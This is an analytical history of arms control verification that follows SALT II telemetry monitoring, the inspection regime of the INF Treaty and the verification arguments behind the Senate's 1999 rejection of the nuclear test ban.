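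This is a good argument if the sensors miss flights at random. If they collect useful data on only half of all flights, they will almost certainly get some from a programme of 20. But Graham's point about the mountains was that the stations in Turkey would miss the same part of every flight. In that case analysts would learn no more about the first stage from 20 tests than from one. Which man was right depended on what aircraft and satellites could pick up instead, and this was secret. The Press' *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears* (1979) reported that the administration had also let it be known that the United States had tracked an SS-18 from Tyuratam to the Kamchatka Peninsula without help from Iran. But following a missile across the Soviet Union is much easier than estimating its weight to within 5 per cent, so this was weaker evidence than it seemed.

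Turner made things harder for the White House by refusing to say in public whether the treaty was verifiable. He called this a "political question" and would discuss only how well he could monitor each provision. He was right to separate monitoring from verification, but some of Carter's aides thought he had a duty to speak up. He eventually gave them most of what they wanted in an unclassified letter of 1 August to Frank Church, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. He wrote that his agencies could monitor most provisions well enough to be confident of preventing "a substantial strategic advantage through cheating". For the few they could not, he believed the Soviet Union would find the risks of cheating greater than the gains.

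The secret briefings seem to have persuaded some doubters. Malcolm Toon, the ambassador in Moscow, had declined to call the treaty verifiable when it was signed, because of the losses in Iran. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in hearings published as *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), that experts in Washington had since convinced him that no militarily significant violation would escape detection. The public had to take this on trust. One presidential aide complained to Newsweek that there were answers to every charge, but they were "three categories above top secret".

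### The rule on encryption

With the Iranian posts gone, the United States needed to get more out of the telemetry it could still intercept. The Soviet Union had begun to encrypt some of its signals, and in late April encryption was one of the last disputes holding up the treaty. The final text let each side encrypt telemetry except "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

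A missile sends back many measurements at once. Data on fuel flow help analysts calculate its launch weight, which the treaty limited, so encrypting those data would probably be a violation. The treaty did not limit accuracy, so the Soviet Union could argue that it was free to encrypt data from the guidance system. The two sides could easily disagree about measurements that served both purposes. If the United States complained about a particular channel, it would reveal something about which signals it could intercept and read.

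The Soviets could also keep data from the Americans without encryption. Robinson (1979), in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, reported that Soviet engineers were developing a recorder that would store test data on board the missile and come down by parachute. He thought this could make the treaty impossible to verify. The ban covered any "deliberate denial" of telemetry that impeded verification, so the United States would have had a strong legal case against the recorder. But winning the argument would not have given it the missing data unless Moscow then changed its practice.

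### What the Intelligence Committee found

The committee reviewed the evidence for itself and produced a classified study of 14 volumes. In October it published a five-page summary, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979). It graded the treaty's limits as follows:

| Kind of provision | Confidence in monitoring it, under current Soviet practices |
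|---|---|
| Most limits on numbers | High or high-moderate |
| Most limits on the characteristics of weapons | High to moderate |
| Some provisions, which the committee did not name | Low |

According to a footnote, these grades implied nothing about military significance. They were also based on the assumption that Soviet practices would not change. The Soviet Union could lower the grades by changing its practices in ways the treaty allowed, and a combination of such changes could "greatly complicate" monitoring of weapons' characteristics.

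The committee concluded from the record of the first SALT agreements that the Soviet Union would exploit every ambiguity in the text, continue nearly all of its concealment and perhaps add more. It also found that American complaints could work. Soviet concealment had stopped growing after the United States protested vigorously in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that dealt with such disputes. The committee added that detecting violations would be of little use to a government without the will to pursue them.

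The committee was nearly as critical of American intelligence. Analysts had overestimated some Soviet deployments and underestimated others. They had not foreseen that the Soviet Union would fit the much larger SS-19 into slightly enlarged silos built for an older missile, or that a new submarine missile would have such a long range. The committee wanted outside experts, briefed on roughly what Moscow was likely to know about American sensors, to invent ways of cheating so that analysts could learn the warning signs. It found that executive officials who needed evidence of possible violations of the first agreements had for a time not received it. It also obtained assurances from three intelligence chiefs that they would keep the committee informed this time. It called parts of the monitoring system "fragile" and said they needed backups and money.

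The committee nevertheless concluded that SALT II "enhances the ability of the United States to monitor" the forces it limited. The treaty permitted some practices that would hinder monitoring, but without it the Soviet Union could hide whatever it liked. *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* (Marsh, 1979) reports that an observer who knew of the classified study said senators could interpret the study either way.

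### Glenn, Jackson and Garn

John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat and former astronaut, wanted to vote for the treaty. He had spent hundreds of hours on verification, and several undecided senators were expected to follow him. In April he planned to voice "very serious doubts" about monitoring and propose remedies in a speech at a submarine christening. Carter, who was still negotiating the treaty, persuaded him in a half-hour phone call to drop those passages. At the ceremony, Rosalynn Carter promised the audience that any treaty her husband signed would be verifiable. Later that month, Glenn told television interviewers that the Senate would not "buy an unverifiable treaty".

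By July, Glenn wanted to urge Moscow not to encrypt any telemetry, to make the administration tell Congress whenever it raised a possible violation with the Soviet Union, and to require advance notice of every ICBM test. The treaty already required notice of some tests, but not of single launches that stayed within a country's own territory. This exempted most Soviet tests, which could fly from Kazakhstan to Kamchatka, but few American tests were exempt because they crossed international waters. With notice of every test, the Pentagon could have had ships, aircraft and satellites ready to record each flight, making up for part of the monitoring ability the United States had lost in Iran. The notice requirement would have needed Soviet agreement, and State Department officials expected Moscow to refuse.

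On 25 October the Foreign Relations Committee considered two of Glenn's proposals in a closed session. By then he was asking it to require, not just urge, a Soviet promise not to impede the collection of telemetry. Guidry (1979) reported in *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* that the committee rejected this and then rejected his proposal for notice of tests by 10 votes to 5. The administration's supporters regarded both as "killer amendments", changes that would force a new negotiation. Glenn said he was disappointed but hopeful, and that his vote would depend on whether the United States could rebuild what it had lost.

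Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, had argued since 1974 that the ceilings favoured the Soviet Union, and at that time he wanted about 50 Backfires counted in the Soviet total. Better sensors would not have satisfied him, because he objected to forces that the treaty openly allowed. Garn, like Glenn, complained about monitoring, but he treated the 1984 date as proof that verification was impossible, whereas Glenn looked for ways to close the gap sooner. Jackson and Garn both belonged to the Intelligence Committee that found the treaty would help monitoring, but that finding did not address Jackson's objection to the limits and fell far short of the certainty Garn wanted.

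### How much verification mattered to the outcome

In late July, Marsh reported that senators increasingly thought adequate verification possible, and were starting to demand higher defence spending instead. Biden had decided that the treaty was verifiable. Barry Goldwater, the Intelligence Committee's senior Republican, had doubted this in March but now agreed, though he still intended to vote no. Sam Nunn, an influential Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, made his support depend on a real increase of 4 to 5 per cent in the defence budget. Kupperman, who thought SALT II unverifiable, had also written that a bad agreement does not stop being bad "by being wholly verifiable".

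The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6 in November. FAS's *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979) reported that eight of the committee's 15 members had held together against every killer amendment, and predicted that the full Senate would probably consent after a few changes. Edward Rowny, a general who had left the negotiating team and advised the committee's Republicans against the treaty, recalled only about 55 votes for it in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny*. He also recalled an Armed Services Committee report that demanded more than a dozen corrections. Both accounts came from people with a stake in the result. UPI's *Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner among 17 senators with concerns* (1979) reported that on 18 December Nunn and the Republican John Warner said 17 other senators shared their "grave concern" but hoped to improve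 the treaty rather than defeat it. If Rowny's count was right, Carter needed about 12 more votes, and this group could have supplied many of them.

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. On 3 January 1980, Carter wrote to Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and asked him to delay the floor debate. The invasion made it much harder for a senator to defend a bargain with Moscow, although the treaty was no harder to monitor, since the invasion had no effect on what American satellites could detect.

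Verification was probably not the main reason SALT II failed. The military balance had become the larger obstacle by the autumn, and Soviet conduct ended any chance of a vote that winter. But doubts about monitoring hurt the treaty by occupying the administration for months and keeping Glenn, and perhaps a few others, from committing themselves while Carter was short of votes. If the United States had kept its monitoring posts in Iran, Carter might have had a stronger majority by December, though there is little reason to think he would have had the 67 votes the treaty needed.

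The two governments kept to the main terms anyway. Carter said in 1980 that the United States would comply if the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. In November, Carter urged Ronald Reagan, who had just beaten him, to continue, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Reagan had criticised SALT during the campaign, but in May 1982 he promised not to undercut the agreements if Moscow showed equal restraint. In 1984 and 1985 he accused the Soviet Union of violations but kept the policy. He abandoned it on 26 May 1986, nearly five months after the treaty would have expired. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists his reasons as the Soviet Union's second new type of ICBM, its excess launchers and bombers, and its encryption of telemetry. The first and third concerned the provisions that had worried Glenn in 1979.

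## Did on-site inspection settle the argument over the INF Treaty?

SALT II had left verification to satellites, radars and listening posts. The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987, also let each country's inspectors onto the other's missile bases. The two countries had three years to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could check every missile the Soviet Union declared, but they could not find out whether it had declared them all. Jesse Helms, the treaty's main opponent in the Senate, built much of his case on that gap.

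### How the inspections worked

Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers as of 1 November 1987, with their locations, photographs and a diagram of each site. Inspectors worked from this list. The treaty provides for four kinds of visit, according to the text published by NTI, a non-profit group concerned with nuclear weapons. The totals below come from *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), a status report by the On-Site Inspection Agency, the American body that carried out the inspections.

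| Inspection | Purpose | Timing | American visits by June 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the declared numbers | July and August 1988 | 117 |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers | Mostly 1988 to 1991 | 137 |
| Closeout | Confirm that a base no longer had a role under the treaty | Within 60 days of the date set for closing it | 100 |
| Short-notice | Recheck current and former sites | 20 a year for three years, 15 for five, then 10 for five | 105 |

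In *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave as head of the agency, General Roland Lajoie said his teams had 60 days to cover 133 listed facilities, or about two a day. He also described a visit to a secret Soviet test range, where several inspectors sheltered from the rain inside a missile canister. Four years earlier, when he was an army attaché in Moscow, he would have been in serious trouble for going within 100 miles of the range.

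For a short-notice inspection, an American team flew to an agreed airport and named the site only after landing. One hour after the team named the site, the Soviets could no longer remove any missile or launcher from it, and they had nine hours to bring the team there. Up to ten inspectors then had 24 hours to inspect it, or 32 if their hosts agreed. According to the inspection rules that FAS reproduces, they could measure and weigh objects and use radiation detectors, but the hosts operated the cameras. By June 1994 each side had used all 105 short-notice inspections the treaty had allowed it up to then.

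Inspectors also lived outside two factories. The Votkinsk plant, in the Urals, had assembled the SS-20, the three-warhead mobile missile that most worried NATO, and still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from the outside, and Lajoie said their second stages were within six inches of being identical. Up to 30 Americans therefore monitored the gate with cameras, ground sensors and an infrared device that measured the outline of whatever came out. They stopped and measured missile rail cars, and could look inside an opened canister eight times a year. Soviet inspectors did the same job at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Lajoie admitted that the Soviets had more likely ways to cheat than smuggling SS-20s through the one gate that Americans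 were watching.

The inspection rights lasted 13 years, but the ban had no end date. The treaty lapsed in August 2019 after the United States withdrew over Russian violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

### Why zero is easier to monitor than a limit

If a treaty let the Soviet Union keep 100 SS-20s, a missile photographed by satellite on a forest road could well be one of the permitted 100. To prove a violation, analysts would have to find 101 at about the same time, while the missiles were moving around. Under a complete ban, one clear photograph would be enough. Moscow had wanted to keep some of its missiles, and accepted a complete ban only in July 1987.

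Some of this advantage applied even before the last missile was gone. The White House explained in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988) that an SS-20 was a violation anywhere except at a listed site or on a permitted journey between listed sites. An SS-20 canister also counted as a missile unless the Soviets could show that it was empty, so American analysts did not have to see inside it.

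A ban also stops much of the activity that keeps a weapon usable. Edward Rowny, the general who had opposed SALT II, was now Reagan's arms control adviser and supported the new treaty. He told the Foreign Relations Committee that without flight tests the Soviets could not rely on hidden missiles for more than a few years.

A ban does not make a hidden missile any easier to find, and it makes each one more valuable because the other side has none. The SS-25 remained legal and looked much like the banned SS-20, so a missile in a photograph might be either. *Trust But Verify*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, suggested that the Soviets could hide SS-20s in SS-25 sheds, which were only three metres longer than the SS-20's own. The negotiators partly addressed this by requiring the Soviets to open the roofs of SS-25 sheds at short notice, up to six times a year while the banned missiles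 were being destroyed, so that American satellites could photograph the inside.

Inspectors could not enter SS-25 bases unless the base had once held SS-20s. Nor could they go inside missile factories, visit the launch sites for research rockets or demand to see a suspicious warehouse that was not on the treaty's list of sites. Maynard Glitman, who had led the negotiations, told senators why in testimony reported in the Los Angeles Times' *No Key Arms Pact Concessions, Negotiators Say*. A right to go anywhere in the Soviet Union would have given Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States, and the administration did not want them in its most sensitive facilities.

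### Missiles that might not be on the list

The Soviet Union declared about 650 SS-20 missiles. The Defense Intelligence Agency believed the Soviets had about 1,000, while the CIA's estimates were closer to the Soviet figure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms*. If the higher estimate was right, the Soviet Union could keep 350 missiles with 1,050 warheads.

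Inspection could not resolve this disagreement between the agencies. A team that found every declared missile in its place would still not know whether others were stored elsewhere. American inspectors eventually watched the Soviets destroy 654 SS-20s, the full number on the updated list, but they would have seen the same thing whichever agency was right.

Helms, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, raised the issue when hearings opened on 25 January 1988. He called the treaty "an engraved invitation to cheat" and said he had classified evidence of a serious Soviet violation. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Paper Fuels Debate on Arms Pact* reports that he had an aide carry a document stamped "Top Secret" to Secretary of State George Shultz, who was testifying on television. Shultz refused to open it and sent it back.

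Helms said that William Webster, the Director of Central Intelligence, had confirmed his allegations in a letter. Paul Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat, replied with a part of apparently the same letter that was less helpful to Helms. *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin* (Press, 1988) gave more of the wording. Webster agreed that Helms's material was accurate in substance, but wrote that by itself it was not "a sufficient basis on which to draw conclusions" about whether the treaty as a whole could be monitored. Both senators had therefore represented him fairly. Webster's distinction was sound, because a doubtful missile count is a reason to worry about one part of the treaty but does not show that the agencies would miss most violations. The public could not judge how serious the doubt was, since Helms did not disclose what the document contained.

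That week Helms also released a letter asking Reagan to halt consideration of the treaty until the agencies had settled their dispute. He feared that other agencies would tone down the Defense Intelligence Agency's draft. The CIA expected Helms to attack the CIA as well. Webster's staff prepared a briefing file that included a point-by-point answer to a long letter Helms had written in 1985 about the agency's competence. The CIA later released part of the file as *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988).

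The administration acknowledged that the Soviets could hide missiles. Paul Nitze told the Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty could not guarantee against it, but he also called its safeguards the most intrusive in the history of arms control, according to Belcher (1988) in *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented*. The House Intelligence Committee had identified the same weakness before the treaty was signed. After a three-year study, it listed stocks of undeployed missiles among the things American surveillance could not monitor well, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*.

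Thomas Halsted, a former spokesman for the arms control agency under Carter, argued in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that hidden missiles mattered little because Moscow had no reason to hide them. He pointed out that the SS-25 could hit any target the SS-20 could, and that the Soviets were free to build more of them now that Reagan had abandoned the SALT II limits. Each side also had more than 10,000 strategic nuclear weapons that the treaty did not touch. This is a strong argument against worrying about cheating, but it also implies that the treaty did little to reduce the danger to Europe. Helms made that point about the SS-25 to argue for rejecting the treaty. Joseph Biden called it a "red herring", although the SS-25's ability to hit the same targets was not in dispute.

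Halsted supported the treaty but thought Reagan's officials had oversold inspection. He wrote that satellites and other technical means would have to supply the grounds for suspicion, and that if inspectors then found nothing, Washington might conclude that the Soviets had moved the evidence. Inspectors depended on satellites even more than he suggested, because a suspicion about an unlisted site gave the United States no right to go there. At Votkinsk, however, inspectors could check whether a closed canister held an SS-25 or an SS-20, which satellites could not do.

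After 21 days of hearings, the Foreign Relations Committee issued a report concluding that critics were "probably" wrong to doubt that satellites could easily detect significant violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Today Will Urge Senate OK of INF Treaty*. It also called the treaty a modest success in military terms, since it abolished only about 3 per cent of the two countries' nuclear arsenals.

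The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence held 15 closed hearings and wrote a 350-page classified report. It asked the Defense Department what military difference cheating would make, and the agencies what the Soviets might gain or lose by it. The committee's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence, United States Senate* (1989) describes this work but, unlike its public findings on SALT II, does not grade confidence in monitoring. The committee was dissatisfied with existing satellites and other sensors, and it obtained a promise of money for better ones.

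### The delay of May 1988

The Foreign Relations Committee had approved the treaty 17 to 2, and the full Senate planned to start debating it on 9 May. Reagan wanted to take the approved treaty to his summit with Gorbachev in Moscow at the end of the month.

Lajoie and his Soviet counterpart, General Vladimir Medvedev, had meanwhile been meeting to work out practical details. FAS's *Joint U.S./Soviet Technical Talks* says they settled more than a hundred points, including whether inspectors could carry a flashlight and a compass. But during these talks, Soviet officers began to interpret some inspection rules more narrowly than the Americans did.

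The Soviets wanted inspectors to look only for fully assembled missiles, not separate stages. But a shed too short for a missile could still hold one of its stages. The first stage of an SS-12, one of the shorter-range missiles, was only 4.38 metres long. The Soviets also wanted to choose which buildings on a base inspectors could enter, and to be able to refuse requests to use cameras and other equipment.

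On 6 May David Boren, the chairman of the Intelligence Committee, listed inspection among four problems that senior Democrats wanted resolved before a vote. The other three were the lack of an agreed definition of a weapon delivery vehicle, doubts about verifying the ban on "futuristic" weapons, and money for satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Senate Democrats Want 4 INF Pact Issues Clarified Before Ratification Vote*. Robert Byrd, the majority leader, put off the debate for two days.

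Glitman testified to Boren's committee in closed session on 9 May but did not reassure it. Boren and the committee's senior Republican, William Cohen of Maine, said they would recommend a longer delay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *INF Treaty in Trouble*. The Los Angeles Times' *INF Pact Debate Put Off in Jolt to Summit Hopes* quoted Boren as seeing "alarming indications" that Moscow was backing away from clear language. Senate leaders postponed the debate until at least the following week, and the White House agreed. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets say verification issues are no problem*, a military commentator for TASS predicted that the two governments would settle the matter quickly.

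American and Soviet negotiators settled the disputed points in three days. Shultz met the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in Geneva on 11 and 12 May, and Glitman and a Soviet general signed a written minute covering those points. Members of the Intelligence and Armed Services Committees had helped the administration draft the American negotiating statement. Under the minute, inspectors could enter every building within a site's boundaries and search any space large enough to hold the specified missile stages. The hosts had to take photographs if an inspector thought something was still unclear.

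At Votkinsk the Americans accepted a compromise. A bare SS-20 was smaller than its canister, so one might have left the plant in a container too small for the inspectors to examine. The Soviets promised not to ship anything between the size of the bare missile and the size of its canister, and the Americans agreed not to inspect anything smaller than the canister. The two sides also agreed that American inspectors could X-ray SS-25 canisters to check for an SS-20 inside.

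In separate notes, the two governments confirmed that the treaty covered future kinds of weapon as well as existing ones. Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, had insisted on this. Later in May the governments gave the notes and the minute the same legal force as the treaty.

The Americans won most of the disputed points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Settle All INF Snags*. Some US officials suspected that Soviet officers had raised these points only to look tough to their superiors, but Shevardnadze said they were serious problems that had required political decisions. The senators' delay worked. Both governments wanted the treaty ready for the summit, and Boren and Cohen were asking Moscow to confirm inspection rights that, in the American view, it had already accepted.

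On 16 May the Foreign Relations, Armed Services and Intelligence Committees all recommended going ahead. Shultz told senators that day that "absolute, 100% verification" did not exist, but that the treaty had what it needed for effective verification, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Way Clear for Final Senate Debate on INF Pact*.

### What won over the sceptics

The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May by 93 votes to 5. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves Major Arms Treaty in Time for Opening of Moscow Summit* (1988) lists the opponents as four Republicans (Helms, Steve Symms, Gordon Humphrey and Malcolm Wallop) and one Democrat, Ernest Hollings. Biden and John Glenn did not vote. The Senate had earlier voted 66 to 30 against an amendment from Wallop that would have made any Soviet violation grounds for American withdrawal.

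Inspection alone does not explain this majority. Senators had heard from Nitze, who supported the treaty, that the Soviets might be able to hide missiles, and they knew the intelligence agencies disagreed about how many SS-20s existed. A senator who needed proof that the Soviets had hidden no missiles had good reason to vote no.

The unequal cuts made the risk easier to accept. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Even if the Soviets had kept 350 SS-20s, they would have given up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. Critics could not easily complain, as Henry Jackson had about SALT II, that the terms favoured Moscow. Bernard Rogers, NATO's former commander, objected because he thought Western Europe needed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory. He would have opposed the treaty even if inspectors could have accounted for every SS-20.

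Reagan's reputation also helped. Alan Cranston, a California Democrat, said at the hearings that nobody would believe "our most virulently anti-Communist President" had let the Soviets fool him. A former negotiator recalled in the Foreign Service Journal (2012) that Republicans wanted a successful treaty in an election year to show that Reagan's military spending had paid off. Since Democrats were almost united, the treaty needed only about 14 of the 46 Republicans, and it got 42. A Democratic president with the same text would probably have won fewer Republican votes, though perhaps still enough.

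The inspections probably mattered most to Republicans who wanted to support Reagan but had doubts about verification. An oral history from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers describes a group led by Dan Quayle that wanted to close or tighten loopholes in the verification rules. John Warner, who had been wary of SALT II, strongly supported the INF Treaty and said after the Geneva meeting that the Soviet answers were clear. Reagan had told the public for years that earlier treaties were unverifiable, and Halsted thought Reagan needed inspections to show that his own treaty could be verified.

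These explanations are hard to separate, because the terms, the president and the inspections had all changed since 1979. The terms and the president probably mattered more, because they gave senators reasons to accept the risk of hidden missiles, a risk that inspectors could not remove. But the inspections also mattered, since a dispute over a few of their rules held up a popular treaty just before a summit.

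James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, thought the treaty would be good for Western security but warned senators that its inspections did not guarantee Soviet compliance. He also urged them not to let the treaty's success rush the United States into an agreement on intercontinental missiles. That agreement would let both sides keep thousands of warheads, so inspectors would have to check a limit instead of a ban.

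## Why did the Senate reject the nuclear test ban in 1999, and how much was verification to blame?

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. President Clinton had signed it in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. James Schlesinger, the former defense secretary who had given the INF Treaty his qualified support, spent August and September 1999 lobbying Republican senators to vote against the test ban. Opponents mainly argued that other countries could carry out small nuclear tests undetected by the United States, and that the United States could not keep its own weapons reliable without testing them. Doubts about verification contributed to the defeat, but leading opponents seem to have cared more about the American stockpile.

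### A ban with no lower limit

The 1974 treaty had allowed underground tests of up to 150 kilotons. The new treaty prohibited "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", with no minimum size and no end date. It did not define an explosion, but American officials took the ban to mean "zero yield". On that reading, a country could use ordinary explosives to compress nuclear material as long as it did not start a self-sustaining chain reaction.

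Outsiders cannot detect the smallest nuclear tests without the tester's cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2008 guide to the arguments, reports that the United States carried out several dozen "hydronuclear" tests during a testing moratorium between 1958 and 1961. Many of them released less nuclear energy than a gram of high explosive.

Senators also disagreed about whether Russia had accepted a zero-yield ban, and better sensors would not help if two countries had different ideas of what they had banned. Richard Shelby, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, cited a Russian official who had said publicly that Russia would continue hydronuclear tests and did not think the treaty prohibited them. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, testified that Russia had committed itself to a ban on even the slightest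 yield, and that the negotiating record proved it. In 2007, however, the State Department wrote that the five main nuclear powers had never agreed on exactly what the treaty banned, so each country would have to decide for itself. This gave Shelby's objection more support than it had in 1999.

### How the monitoring system works

The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System of 321 stations. Of these, 170 seismic stations would detect waves in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations would detect sound in the oceans, 60 infrasound stations would detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 radionuclide stations would sample the air for radioactive particles. All the countries that have signed the treaty can see the data. The United States also has its own monitoring network, which includes satellites.

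Seismic stations matter most for detecting underground tests. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so it produces strong pressure waves that begin abruptly. In an earthquake, two sides of a fault slide past each other, which produces strong shear waves and a more gradual start. Seismometers have great difficulty distinguishing a small nuclear explosion from a conventional one, but radionuclide stations can sometimes show which it was. A nuclear explosion creates radioactive xenon, a gas that does not bind to rock, so it can seep to the surface and drift for thousands of miles.

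If doubts remained, inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, as long as 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council agreed. These inspections cannot take place until the treaty enters into force.

In 1999 Paul Robinson, the director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, said the negotiators had informally aimed for a system that could detect tests of about 1 kiloton (1,000 tons) if nobody tried to hide them. The National Academy of Sciences reported in 2002 that, across most of Europe, Asia and North Africa, the system would detect tests in hard rock as small as 30 to 60 tons. Coverage is uneven. The nearest stations are 783 kilometres from China's test site, 1,112 from Russia's and 249 from the American site in Nevada. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who directs the pro-treaty group, said the system was working better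 than its negotiators had envisioned but that very small explosions might still escape detection.

A tester can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The hot gas expands into the empty space and pushes on the walls more gently than it would if the bomb were packed tightly in rock, so less of the energy becomes seismic waves. Larry Turnbull of the CIA considered this a credible way to cheat. The Academy accepted that it was possible but listed ten difficulties, including digging the cavity in secret, keeping the yield from exceeding the plan, and containing the radioactive gas. It concluded that a country could not reliably hide a test above 1 or 2 kilotons.

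This was an improvement on 1988, when experts agreed only that they could effectively monitor muffled tests above 10 kilotons. American scientists are still working on the problem. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reported an experiment with conventional explosives that was meant to make muffled tests easier to spot.

### What senators heard about small tests

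In early October 1999, press reports suggested that the CIA could not tell whether Russia was secretly carrying out very small nuclear tests at its Arctic site. On 5 October, the Armed Services Committee questioned experts from the CIA and the weapons laboratories behind closed doors. John Warner, now its chairman, described the session in general terms the next day in the Congressional Record (1999). He said that much of the information was less than 18 months old, and that it had led the intelligence agencies to decide to replace their 1997 estimate of how well they could monitor the ban. They expected to finish the new estimate late that year or early the next. The Senate voted a week after Warner spoke, without waiting for it, although in 1990 senators had waited nearly two years for a similar estimate before voting on the earlier test treaty.

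Warner also reported that William Cohen, the defense secretary, had confirmed in open session that the United States would not be able to detect low-yield tests. (Cohen, as a Republican senator, had helped hold up the INF Treaty over its inspection rules.) Warner dismissed the right to on-site inspections because the United States would need the approval of 30 countries on the treaty's Executive Council. Joseph Biden had worked out how the council was likely to vote and thought 30 votes would be easy to get, since most members had their own reasons to want tests exposed.

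Arlen Specter, a Republican who supported the treaty, said in the Congressional Record of 8 October 1999 that there had also been a five-hour secret briefing. Warner had told Republicans that there was an adequate record for voting no. When Specter asked him, Warner agreed that the record was also adequate for voting yes. Since Warner, a fair-minded opponent of the treaty, thought the evidence could support either vote, it probably did not decide the matter by itself.

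### Could a hidden test be useful?

Cohen and General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that some small tests might go undetected but said these would not be militarily significant. Six former defense secretaries, including Schlesinger, Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, wrote that tests below 1 kiloton "can both go undetected and be militarily useful". The two groups could contradict each other partly because a "small" test might be anything from a fraction of a gram to a kiloton. The middle column of this table summarises expert opinions that the Congressional Research Service collected on tests of particular sizes. The last column applies the Academy's findings on concealment.

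| Size of test | What the tester might gain | Could the tester hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| A few pounds | Checks on the safety of a weapon | Yes |
| 100 tons | Little help in developing weapons | Possibly, in a cavity |
| 500 tons | Data on a critical step in a thermonuclear weapon's first stage | Possibly, in a cavity |
| 1 to 2 kilotons | Improvements to simple fission weapons | At the limit, even in a cavity |
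| Above 20 kilotons | Development of new thermonuclear weapons | No |

Cohen's reply works well for the smallest tests, which would reveal little to weapons designers, and for the largest, which are impossible to hide. It is weaker for tests in between. The 500-ton row comes from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government and whose 1995 report Clinton relied on when he decided to seek a zero-yield ban. They wrote that 500-ton tests would let American designers study how the gas that boosts a weapon's first stage ignites. Such tests would presumably be useful to Russian designers too, so the former secretaries were right on this point.

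But a useful test need not change the military balance. The Academy argued that Russia and China could already do enormous damage with weapons they had tested, and that the little they could hide would not add much. However, John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought Russia could use small tests to gain confidence in designs it would then scale up. He also feared that American allies might start to doubt that the United States would protect them if Russia had modern low-yield weapons and the United States did not.

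Kathleen Bailey and Robert Barker, two former officials who opposed the treaty, worried about new nuclear states because a weapon of even 1 or 2 kilotons could devastate a city centre. They were right about the damage, but a new nuclear state would find it hardest to hide a test, because it would have no experience of predicting a yield or containing the gas. Experts on both sides agreed that such a state could build a simple bomb without testing it, in which case neither the ban nor better monitoring would make much difference.

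Supporters should have claimed less. An experienced nuclear power might have gained a little from a hidden test, at some risk of exposure. The United States could have tolerated this as long as its own weapons remained clearly good enough, but many opponents doubted that they would.

### The argument about the stockpile

The six former secretaries told Senate leaders that the treaty would have "one dominant, inescapable result", a decline in confidence in American weapons. Nuclear weapons contain thousands of parts, and some of these corrode or decay. Manufacturers close and processes change, so replacement parts are never quite the same as the originals. After 30 years without tests, nobody in the laboratories would have designed or tested a weapon. The secretaries recalled that the Navy had entered the Second World War with poorly tested torpedoes, and that 47 torpedo aircraft at the Battle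 of Midway failed to damage any Japanese ships.

Clinton proposed to rely on the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which used inspections, laboratory experiments and computer simulation in place of nuclear tests. It cost about $4.5 billion a year and would take about another decade to complete. On 7 October, the directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators that they were heading into "uncharted waters". The next day they wrote that they were confident a fully supported programme would work. Cohen said he would not support the treaty without the programme.

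The two sides also used different figures on past defects. The secretaries quoted a 1993 report by the first President Bush, which found that about a third of the weapon designs fielded since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems that appeared later. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* replied that tests had discovered fewer than 1 per cent of some 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993. Both figures can be correct, because inspectors found nearly all the defects by taking weapons apart, but engineers sometimes wanted a test to show that a repair had worked. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, told the Foreign Relations Committee that engineers could avoid needing such tests by rebuilding parts to the original specifications.

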